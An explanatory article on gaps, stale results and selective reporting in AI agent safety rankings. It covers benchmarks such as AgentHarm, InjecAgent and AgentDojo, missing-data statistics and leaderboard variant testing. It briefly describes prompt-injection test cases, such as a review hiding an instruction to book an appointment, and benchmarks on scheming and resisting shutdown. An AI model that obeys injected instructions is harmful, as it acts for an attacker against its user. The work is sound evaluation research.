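# Missing, outdated and selectively chosen model results in AI agent safety rankings

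## What an agent safety ranking contains and why it has gaps

An agent safety ranking lists AI models from safest to least safe, based on how they behave as agents. An agent here means a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Developers use these rankings to pick a model for a product, and outsiders use them to judge the companies that make the models.

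The ranked list is made from a table in which each row is a model, each column is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them), and each cell holds that model's result on that benchmark. The models in the table form the roster. Some benchmarks count successful attacks and others count correct judgements, so whoever builds the ranking first converts every result into a safety score, where higher means safer. They then sort the rows by one column or a combination of columns.

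The columns are often uneven. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and got usable results for 21, 22, 19 and 5 of them. Here are five of their rows on two of the benchmarks, with safety scores from 0 to 1:

| Model | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | 0.89 |
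| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.60 | no result |
| Command-R | 0.17 | no result |

The table gives no basis for guessing Command-R's AgentHarm score from its very poor InjecAgent score. Llama-3.1-8B is near the bottom on InjecAgent and at the top on AgentHarm. Across the 19 models with both results, the rank correlation is −0.33, so if anything, models that rank higher on one benchmark tend to rank lower on the other.

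### A result belongs to a model and its scaffold

A language model only produces text on its own. The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model, turns it into an agent. It describes the available tools, carries out the model's tool calls, feeds the results back and controls when the agent stops. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold. In *AgentHarm* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues reported a harm score of 48.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o with a basic prompt. Adding a ReAct prompt, which has the model write out its reasoning before each action, lowered the score to 32.8%. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests lowered it to 16.6%, close to the 13.5% that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with the basic prompt.

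Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *InjecAgent*, found something similar for GPT-4. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time with a ReAct prompt and 6.6% of the time with OpenAI's built-in function calling. This comparison is less controlled because the function-calling version was, by their description, fine-tuned for tool use, which may explain part of the drop.

So "GPT-4o on AgentHarm" does not identify a cell until someone states the scaffold, which tables assembled from published scores often omit. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which gathers scores from developers and independent testers, warns that they may differ in prompting, reasoning budget, test code, benchmark version and date. When two sources disagree about a cell, it gives the developer's release post the highest priority and the benchmark's own leaderboard the lowest. That is reasonable for the paper's aim of predicting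 roughly how a model will score, but a safety ranking that used the same rule would favor each developer's scores for its own models over those from other sources.

### Four benchmarks

The two columns above belong to a group of four benchmarks that will recur throughout. They test rather different things.

AgentHarm tests how agents respond to plainly malicious requests from users. Its 110 base tasks, expanded to 440 variants, use simulated tools and cover 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. A grader checks each run against a hand-written list of criteria, and the harm score is the average share of criteria that the agent met. The benchmark tracks refusals separately.

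In InjecAgent, the user is innocent and an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as a dentist review that tells the agent to book an appointment. The benchmark pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, for a total of 1,054 cases. Its headline number is the share of valid outputs in which the attack succeeds, which excludes answers the scorer cannot interpret.

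*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also plants instructions in what the agent reads, but it lets the agent work through a whole task in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency or bank. It combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. Code then checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

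In *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), a model reads 569 stored records of other agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe, without acting itself. The paper ranks models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the "unsafe" label. A model that answers "unsafe" every time has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, 52.7%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of their 21 models scored below that, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

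### Three ways a table goes wrong

The most obvious fault is a missing result, either because nobody ran the test or because nobody managed to finish it. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested twelve models on four benchmarks and got all but one of the 48 results. The missing one is for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on AgentHarm, where the provider's rate limits kept stopping the run. Maverick also had by far the worst InjecAgent result of the twelve, with 42% of attacks succeeding against 2% for the next worst, so it is the model for which a reader would most want another result.

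A reported score can also leave out some of a benchmark's tasks. Andriushchenko and colleagues skipped about 16% of AgentHarm's tasks for Google's Gemini models because the API returned an error whenever a function call had no arguments. The Gemini scores are therefore based on fewer tasks than the other models' scores.

A filled cell can also be out of date. In November 2025, a Princeton University leaderboard, *AgentHarm Benchmark*, ranked six models with one run each, the newest from December 2024. Those results may be correct for the versions tested. Errors arise when a reader applies them to whichever model now has the same product name, or when a provider changes the model behind an endpoint (the named address testers use to call it) without changing the name. Benchmarks also change. R-Judge's paper describes 569 records, but Wang and colleagues counted 571 in its public files.

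Even when every cell in a ranking is full and current, someone may have chosen the results or the models with the outcome in mind. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses Meta's testing of Llama 4 as its reference case. Meta privately tested 27 variants on a public comparison platform, then released the best one. Readers of the leaderboard never saw the other 26 results.

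Every score is partly luck, so choosing the best of many scores favors the luckiest. If all 27 variants were exactly as good as a rival, and each had an independent 5% chance of beating it by a margin that looks significant, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95^27, or about 75%. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the true inflation is smaller. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the variants are. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants there were or how similar they are.

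The choice of which models to include can skew a finding as much as the choice of which results to report. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off among seven models, where those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random seven-model subsets of those 18 produce a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The original seven weren't chosen to produce a trade-off, but someone who wanted to show one could have picked seven models that did.

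### Three kinds of missing data

Why scores are missing matters more than how many are missing. Statisticians classify the reasons with a scheme that goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. Let O stand for everything the analyst can see, including facts such as a model's price, M for the missing scores that the table would contain if every run had succeeded, and R for the pattern of full and empty cells.

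- Missing completely at random: P(R | O, M) = P(R). The pattern has nothing to do with any of the data.
- Missing at random: P(R | O, M) = P(R | O). The pattern may depend on what the analyst can see, but once that is known, the absent scores make no further difference.
- Missing not at random: P(R | O, M) still depends on M. The chance that a result is absent depends on what the result would have been.

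van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, explains the scheme with a weighing scale. The battery may run out, which is bad luck. The scale may fail more often on soft surfaces, which does no lasting damage if someone noted the surface. Or it may fail more often under heavy objects, and then the surviving measurements make the objects look lighter than they are.

When a provider's outage happens to fall in the hour of an agent's test run, results go missing at random. The ranking loses information, but the remaining results are still a fair sample. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, also treat gaps caused by rate limits and slow responses as random. That seems a bit generous, because missing outputs can be concentrated in a few models. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, lost only 1.15%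 of its outputs, but 217 of the 232 missing outputs came from two of its eighteen models, and one of those two lost six of its 27 workplace-chat scenarios entirely. When *SlopBench* rescored every model on only the scenarios that all of them had completed, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, but seven models in the middle changed position.

It is sensible to check whether models with incomplete results differ from the rest. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that 181 of the 4,576 models on a large public leaderboard had incomplete results. The paper found no link between incompleteness and model size, release date or overall performance, and excluded those models. This check can detect only differences in characteristics the analyst can observe.

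Gaps caused by price can sometimes be corrected. Suppose a roster has six cheap models with an average safety score of 0.5 and four costly ones with an average of 0.7, for a true average of 0.58. An evaluator short of money tests all the cheap models and only two of the costly ones, chosen without regard to their likely scores. If those two also average 0.7, the plain average of the eight results is 0.55. Weighting each price class by its share of the full roster restores the average to 0.58. This works because prices are public and, within each price class, the choice of which models to skip was unrelated to safety. If the evaluator had skipped all four costly models, their scores would still count as missing at random, but there would be no costly-model results to reweight.

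If a developer runs AgentHarm on its new model and withholds a poor score, the published scores make models look better than they are. Readers cannot distinguish this gap from one caused by an outage. Even the people who ran the test may not know why a result is missing. Wang and colleagues left Command-R's AgentHarm result blank because they could not tell from their saved records whether the model's own behaviour or the way requests reached it had caused the gap. For such cases, van Buuren recommends finding out more about the causes or testing how much the conclusions change under different assumptions. He warns that most simple fixes work only when data are missing completely at random.

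### Why safety rankings are more exposed

Capability rankings have these problems too, and the Llama 4 episode happened on one. The problems are worse in safety rankings, partly because of developers' incentives. A strong coding score helps sell a model, and buyers notice when it is missing. A poor AgentHarm score is published evidence that the model will help with fraud, and probably few customers would have asked for it. It is hard to establish how often developers withhold such scores, since a withheld result leaves no trace, but they clearly have an incentive to do so.

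Safety tests also look like attacks, which gives providers a reason to block them that they don't have with maths problems. One AgentHarm task asks the agent to find someone on the dark web who can forge a passport, and a provider's filter may well stop this request before the model answers. Qu and colleagues class items that trigger safety mechanisms as missing not at random. The blocks fall on the most dangerous items, which the test exists to measure, so the ranking depends on how the evaluator scores a blocked run.

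A model can look safe because it fails at harmful tasks, not because it refuses them. A model that cannot operate its tools scores badly on a capability benchmark but well on AgentHarm, because a failed attempt at a harmful task meets few of the grader's criteria. The Princeton leaderboard ranked Meta's Llama-3.1-405B safest of its six models, with a harm score of 7.5%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.6%. Yet Claude refused more of the harmful requests, 88% against 80%. Llama ranked higher because it met only 38% of the criteria on the requests it had not refused, while Claude met 92%. On harmless versions of the same tasks, Llama scored 27% and Claude 75%. The scaffold may be part of the cause, since Andriushchenko and colleagues had noticed that Llama 3.1 models often struggled to write tool calls in the format their test expected.

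Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same pattern on AgentDojo, where more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they fell for the attack. Li and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". They found that 24 of the 40 agent safety benchmarks they surveyed report safety but not whether the agent can do anything useful.

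When a broken setup lowers a capability score, the developer complains and the bug gets fixed, but nobody has much reason to look for the same bug when it raises a safety score. Safety scores for weak models also tend to rest on the least evidence. On InjecAgent, Wang and colleagues found that the valid-output rate, the share of test items on which a model gave an answer the scorer could use, rose with general capability (a correlation of +0.55). Llama-3.1-8B, the model at the top of their AgentHarm column, had the lowest rate, with usable answers on 116 of 300 items.

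## Measuring how much of the table is filled

Gaps are easy to count, and it makes sense to count them before paying for new runs. The basic measure is the fill rate, the share of model–benchmark cells that hold a result. For M models, B benchmarks and N results, it is N / (M × B). Wang and colleagues had 22 models, four benchmarks and 21 + 22 + 19 + 5 = 67 usable results, for a fill rate of 67/88, or 76%.

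That figure depends mostly on one column. Seventeen of the 21 missing results are for a single benchmark, which has results for only five models. The other three benchmarks are 94% full (62 of 66 cells), and eighteen models have results on all three. Requiring the fourth benchmark as well would have left at most five models. An audit should therefore give the fill rate of every row and column, because the overall average is the same whether the gaps are mostly in one column or spread across the table.

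One missing result can exclude a model from a comparison, even when the table is nearly full. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, covered 94 of the 95 combinations of 19 models and five scaffolds. It lacked a result for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the Hermes scaffold. Comparisons between scaffolds use only the 18 models that ran in all five, so they leave out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's four other results.

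A filled cell may also cover only part of a benchmark. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 35 guardrail models, which label text as safe or unsafe, on 44 datasets. Only one of the 1,540 cells is empty, but another 81 are based on incomplete data because the comparison drops every item for which a model returned no usable verdict. In the worst case, 421 of a dataset's 1,709 items (25%) were missing, and that cell still counted as much as a complete one. An auditor who has item-level records should compute the fill rate over items as well as cells.

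### Which models share a benchmark

Two tables with the same fill rate can support very different comparisons. Suppose four models each have results on two of four benchmarks, A to D:

| Model | Benchmarks run in table 1 | Benchmarks run in table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | A, B | B, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D |
| 4 | C, D | D, A |

Both tables are 50% full. In table 1, nobody can compare model 1 with model 3. If model 3 has higher safety scores, it may be safer, or C and D may be easier benchmarks. In table 2, models 1 and 3 don't share a benchmark either, but model 2 shares B with model 1 and C with model 3. An analyst can estimate the gap between models 1 and 3 by adding the gap between models 1 and 2 on B to the gap between models 2 and 3 on C.

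Overlaps can be counted using a matrix R with a 1 for each filled cell of the table and a 0 for each empty one. The matrix product R·Rᵀ gives the number of benchmarks that each pair of models shares. For models i and j, this number is the sum over benchmarks b of R(i,b) × R(j,b). A search for links starts from any model and marks every benchmark that model has a result on. It then marks every model with a result on those benchmarks, and repeats both steps until there is nothing new to mark. If some models remain unmarked, the table has separate parts.

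Software won't necessarily warn anyone about this. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a statistical model with suitable prior assumptions will still produce estimates across separate parts of a table, although the data contain no evidence for them. The simplest safeguard is to run one benchmark on every model, which links the whole table. Linking M models and B benchmarks takes at least M + B − 1 results, so 24 of the 100 cells are enough for 20 models and five benchmarks if those results connect every model and benchmark.

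A link is a weak basis for a safety comparison, though. Adding gaps along a chain assumes that two models differ by about the same amount on every benchmark. InjecAgent and AgentHarm rank models in slightly opposite orders, so a chain that runs through both could easily show the wrong model as safer. Chains also add noise. The indirect comparison in table 2 uses four results instead of two, which doubles the error variance if all results are equally noisy. The check is useful for ruling comparisons out, but a pair that passes may still be a bad comparison.

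### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which measures agents' capabilities, not their safety, has an unusually detailed record of coverage. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) selected nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They tested nine models, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort, so their table has 12 rows.

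They also looked up which of these cells earlier work had filled. AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, had no earlier result for any of the twelve rows. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, most earlier results came from language models working without tools, so they were not agent results. The agent results that did exist usually came from different scaffolds. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for the same scaffold on four or more of the listed models. Very few of the comparisons in a ranking based on the published scores would therefore have been fair.

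HAL's own table was almost complete, with results in 106 of 108 cells. It did not stay that way. Hardy and colleagues analyzed a later version of the data with 54 model configurations, where the same model at two reasoning settings counts as two:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Configurations tested | Share of the 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 34 | 63% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 24 | 44% |
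| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 23 | 43% |
| GAIA | 165 | 21 | 39% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 19 | 35% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18 | 33% |
| SciCode | 65 | 17 | 31% |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 13 | 24% |
| USACO | 307 | 13 | 24% |

The counts add up to 182 filled cells out of 486, or 37%. Between the two versions, the number of rows rose from 12 to 54, but the number of rollouts (single attempts at a task) rose only 38%, from 21,730 to 29,923. Most of the new models have results on only a few benchmarks.

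Nine configurations have results on all nine benchmarks, so any two benchmarks have at least nine configurations in common. These nine account for 81 of the 182 results. The other 45 configurations share the remaining 101, an average of 2.2 benchmarks each.

The column counts show how little those 45 configurations overlap. Without the nine complete rows, CORE-Bench Hard has 25 configurations, which form 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 pairs. Adding up the pairs in all nine columns gives 683 cases of a pair sharing a benchmark. The 45 configurations form 990 pairs, so the average pair shares 0.69 benchmarks. At least 307 pairs (31%) share none, and more do if some pairs share several. When a pair shares no benchmark, any claim that one model is better than the other depends entirely on chains of comparisons through other configurations.

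Coverage is even lower when scaffolds are counted. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, HAL has two scaffolds and 13 configurations but covers only 14 of the 26 possible combinations. Just one configuration ran in both scaffolds, so there is only one model for checking whether a USACO score reflects the model or the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two of 24 configurations ran in both.

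### How filtering makes a table look fuller

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* starts from a much larger and emptier table of published scores, the BenchPress matrix. The paper first searched the release posts and technical documents of a few widely discussed models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It then added every competitor named there and repeated the search until no new models appeared. It filled some of the remaining gaps from several public leaderboards.

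In May 2026 the raw table had 188 models, 316 benchmarks and 4,493 scores in 59,408 cells, a fill rate of 7.6%. Merging near-duplicate models and benchmark versions left the rate unchanged. The next step was a filter that keeps only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. Removing a benchmark takes a score away from each model that had one, which can push a model below 15, so the filter has to run again until nothing more drops out. Stricter thresholds give denser tables:

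| Scores required | Fill rate | Scores kept | Models × benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| no minimum | 7.6% | 4,493 | 188 × 316 |
| 15 per model, 8 per benchmark | 23.3% | 2,604 | 84 × 133 |
| 15 per model, 12 per benchmark | 36.7% | 1,811 | 61 × 81 |
| 15 per model, 16 per benchmark | 47.6% | 1,337 | 53 × 53 |
| 20 per model, 16 per benchmark | n/a | 0 | nothing left |

The study uses the 84 × 133 version, which has three times the fill rate of the raw table without any new tests. Merging and filtering removed 55% of the models, 58% of the benchmarks and 42% of the scores. That is reasonable for a study of how scores relate to each other, but bad for a safety ranking, because the filter removes the models about which least is known, and readers can't check whether those models are safe. A ranking that reports its fill rate after filtering should also report how many models it started with.

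Full coverage is rare even in the filtered table. The common support of a group of models is the set of benchmarks on which all of them have results. The largest complete blocks the study lists are 42 models with a common support of 4 benchmarks, 11 models with 7, 7 models with 10 and 6 models with 13. Ranking more of these models on complete data therefore means using fewer benchmarks.

Like HAL, the BenchPress matrix became emptier as it grew, because developers keep creating benchmarks faster than anyone fills in the old ones. By late August 2026 it had 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores. The number of scores had nearly doubled, but the fill rate had fallen to 4.3%. The filter that produced a table 23.3% full in May produced one 15.0% full in August.

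The paper contradicts itself on how many of these scores come from the developers themselves. According to its text, roughly half of the scores come from sources outside the model's own provider, but according to a figure caption, about four in five come from the provider's own materials. Both could be roughly right if the second number includes scores that one developer published for a competitor's model, which release posts often contain. Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, the released dataset, has a source type and address for every score, so a count could resolve the contradiction, but neither number is safe to cite until someone publishes that count.

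### Coverage of safety benchmarks

The filtered BenchPress matrix has 26 benchmarks for agents and tool use, 23 for mathematics, 21 for coding and one labeled safety. Its 133 columns don't include AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo or R-Judge. Developers' release posts and the popular leaderboards are therefore poor places to look for agent safety scores, and someone building a ranking will have to run most of the tests or find specialist collections.

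One such collection is Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, which gathers results item by item. Its largest entries for HarmBench, XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests, which test how chat models respond to harmful or harmful-sounding requests, cover 81 systems each. Its agent safety entries cover far fewer, with 29 systems for AgentDojo, 23 for LLMail-Inject (attacks on email agents) and seven for OS-Harm (agents that operate a computer). The data bank can include only what testers release, so these counts understate how much testing has happened. The gap is still plausible, because a chat test usually needs one reply per item, while an agent test needs a working environment and a long series of model calls.

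The data bank's table for AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, has 29 rows and 1,081 items, and 74% of its cells hold a result. This rate isn't directly comparable to HAL's 37%, which counts whole benchmarks rather than items within a single benchmark. Some of the missing results may be due to the benchmark's growth. It originally had 726 user tasks and security cases, so a model tested only on those would have results for about 67% of the current items.

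The choice of models is a bigger problem than the missing results. Seven of the table's 29 rows repeat a model from another row with a defense added, such as GPT-4o with a filter that limits its tools, which leaves 22 distinct models. The latest date in any model's name is February 2025. The fill rate covers only listed models, so a benchmark can keep a high rate by never adding new ones. Adding ten rows for current models with no results would lower this table's rate from 74% to 55%. A sensible approach is to decide which models belong in the table, including those with no results yet, before computing the rate.

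How much of the table is filled also depends on who reports the results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports developers published at model release and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data workers and content moderators. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

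Third parties can't fill every gap, since only the developer knows what went into the training data or what moderators earn. But anyone with access to a model can run agent safety benchmarks, as they can the bias tests. The study covers foundation models before anyone builds products on them, and it excludes joint evaluations with groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because those focus on other risks. Its evidence is more about developers' reporting habits than about agent safety scores.

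A fill rate covers only the columns a table already has, so it cannot show that a topic is missing. Li and colleagues sorted 40 agent safety benchmarks by the risks they cover and rated coverage as high for tool misuse, privacy, memory and interactions between agents. They rated it low for environment and ecosystem risks, such as physical harm or malicious components in an agent's supply chain. Coverage was very low for robustness, such as whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rewords the situation. Only six of the 40 benchmarks test the agent's own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, compared with 13 that plant attacks in the agent's environment.

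One person made the initial ratings, and the language models that checked them were shown his ratings first, so the borderline ratings are somewhat uncertain. The contrast between the most extreme ratings is probably sound. A ranking built from the most popular columns can be 100% filled and still contain no results on whether an agent would resist being switched off.

### What the gaps follow

Cost explains some of the absences in HAL. Online Mind2Web and USACO have by far the most tasks, about 300 each, and the fewest configurations. Across the nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between number of tasks and number of configurations is −0.64. Nine benchmarks is a small sample, and AssistantBench has the fewest tasks but also a below-average number of configurations, so cost can't be the only cause. The two blanks in HAL's original table are also consistent with this explanation. Both are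 for Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, and that model cost $15 per million input tokens when Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents.

Old and new models differ in which benchmarks they have results on, not simply in how many. In the BenchPress matrix, developers report results for new models on different benchmarks from those they used for older ones, so the two generations share fewer benchmarks than their separate fill rates suggest. The newest models, which people are choosing between now, tend to be missing altogether from public agent safety data, as AgentDojo's roster shows.

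Coverage is also concentrated in a few companies. Of the 84 models in the filtered BenchPress matrix, 63 come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, while Mistral, Cohere and ByteDance have one each. This is partly because some companies release more models than others, and partly because the search used competitors' release posts, which makes models that competitors don't mention hard to find.

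None of these audits can show whether results are missing because they were bad or because someone expected them to be, which is the hardest thing to establish. Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers and found that they give social impact disclosures low priority unless these help with product adoption or legal compliance. That would leave many cells empty without anyone hiding a bad score, but developers who were hiding bad scores would also have a reason to give this explanation.

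To test for selective reporting, an outsider can run the benchmark, using the same scaffold, on models whose developers published a score and models whose developers didn't. If the second group does clearly worse after allowing for price and age, selective reporting becomes a much more likely explanation for the missing scores. This is a better test than checking whether models missing a score on one safety benchmark do worse on another, which won't help much when the benchmarks disagree, as InjecAgent and AgentHarm do.

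## Choosing the models and scaffolds to test

The choice of models and scaffolds affects what a ranking appears to show, as well as how complete its table is. Evaluators should choose both before they see any scores, and allow for the possibility that developers have already been selective.

### Small rosters produce false patterns

Wang and colleagues saw a trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm on seven models (a correlation of −0.64) that vanished on 18 (+0.02). This is less surprising than it sounds. If two benchmarks are unrelated, seven models will still give a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction about 27% of the time, and one as strong as −0.64 about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues' random subsets, a quarter of which reached 0.5, fit this well. With 18 models and unrelated benchmarks, the chance of reaching 0.5 falls to 3 or 4%.

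For n models, the typical error of a rank correlation near zero is about 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.41 for seven models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.20 for 26. So the result on 18 models makes a strong trade-off unlikely, but a moderate one could still exist. Wang and colleagues calculated that 18 models give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.62 or stronger.

Models from the same developer also tend to behave alike, so 18 models provide less evidence than 18 independent ones would. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39. In their published scores, leaving out OpenAI's six models gives the lowest correlation, and leaving out Meta's three gives the highest. The correlation of −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm was more stable, staying between −0.51 and −0.23 whichever developer they removed.

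More test items would not have made up for having only seven models. When AgentHarm's tasks were repeatedly split in half, the model scores from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.93, so each model's score was fairly stable. The scores were good enough to compare those seven models, but seven models are too few to show how the two benchmarks relate in general.

The 18 models date from 2024 and 2025, and the result may not hold for newer ones. Wang and colleagues later added 2026 models to parts of their study but didn't run AgentHarm on them. They did test whether models would refrain from blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the original 21 models, those with more general knowledge tended to do worse on this test (a correlation of −0.45). Among 19 newer models, there was almost no relationship (+0.07). Chance could easily have affected these correlations because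 the groups are small, but a pattern from one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

### Developers who test many versions

Developers can also choose which models to test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, the platform where Meta tested its Llama 4 variants. Users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to calculate a score for each model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should beat it about 64% of the time.

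The study drew on about two million of these contests and 243 public models. It found that developers could test unreleased models under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and withdraw any model they chose. From January to March 2025, Meta had 27 such models on the main leaderboard and 16 more on a separate one for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none.

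The Llama 4 entry that Meta did make public wasn't the model that people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. One row in a table of published scores can therefore combine results from several models under a single name.

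### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model. Each has a true safety score of 80, but luck makes each one score either 78 or 82 with equal chance. The better of the two scores is 82 in three of the four equally likely outcomes and 78 in the other, so it averages (3 × 82 + 78) / 4 = 81. A developer who publishes only the better score therefore overstates the model's safety by one point on average.

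The gain grows with the number of versions. If the errors follow a normal distribution and all versions are equally good, the best score exceeds the true one by this much on average:

| Versions tested | Average excess, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

On 100 pass-or-fail tasks, the score of a model with a true pass rate of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If 27 versions of the model had that same true rate and independent errors, the best score would average 88%, 8 points above the true rate. Versions of one model share many errors, though, and a correlation of r between the errors multiplies that excess by √(1 − r). With r = 0.75, the best score would average 84%.

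The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator who tries several prompts or scaffolds on a model and reports the safest result.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Most of them work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. The researchers disclose this affiliation, and the experiments are simple enough that it probably had little effect on the scores.

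### What Arena replied and what it changed

Arena, as the platform now calls itself, disputed the size of the effect, pointing out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error of about 20 points either way. That's true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

Arena's objection to the study's simulation was stronger. It said that the boost of more than 100 points in the original version came from a spread of model quality that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. The current version's main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary box still gives about 100 points from testing ten. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

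A rough calculation supports Arena's number. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 347/√n points. That is about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points from luck. After 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's current policy, it would gain about 25 points.

But this covers only luck. A developer who tests genuinely different versions also learns which one voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That's fair if the developer releases the winning version and readers want to know what Arena's voters like, but the result isn't much help to someone who downloads a different version.

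Arena also denied giving big companies special treatment. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's systems could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It promised to state this rule explicitly in its policy, which suggests that the rule had not been clear to everyone.

The rules then changed in stages. In May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) marked a score as provisional if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release, until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied a similar mark to every model tested anonymously before release. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena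 removes the model until it can retest it.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules and still lets developers test several private variants and see the results in private. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Arena has done neither, so readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

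New votes are a good way to correct lucky scores, but an ordinary safety benchmark has no equivalent. AgentHarm's public tasks are the same every month, so a lucky score stands until somebody reruns the test. The nearest substitute is for an independent tester to run the released model, ideally on tasks the developer has never seen.

### The winner's curse

A ranking exaggerates the top score even if every developer submits one model and publishes the result. Sorting models by a noisy score tends to put lucky models at the top and unlucky ones at the bottom. This is called the winner's curse. It also means that the last-place model in a safety ranking will usually look somewhat less safe than it is.

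Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of the problem with a bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the benchmark's own tasks. For a benchmark with N tasks, the method works like this:

1. Draw m tasks at random, with replacement, where m is smaller than N. The paper uses N^0.9, rounded down, so 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500.
2. Score and rank all the models on those m tasks.
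3. Take the model in first place and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat thousands of times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/N).

The result is an estimate of how much the top score is inflated. The last step is needed because small samples are noisier than the full benchmark and so exaggerate the effect. The method uses fewer than N tasks because an ordinary bootstrap can go wrong when several models are nearly tied, which is when the winner's curse is worst. The same steps give an adjustment for each lower rank.

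Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Four of them show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Adjusted | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| τ²-bench Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
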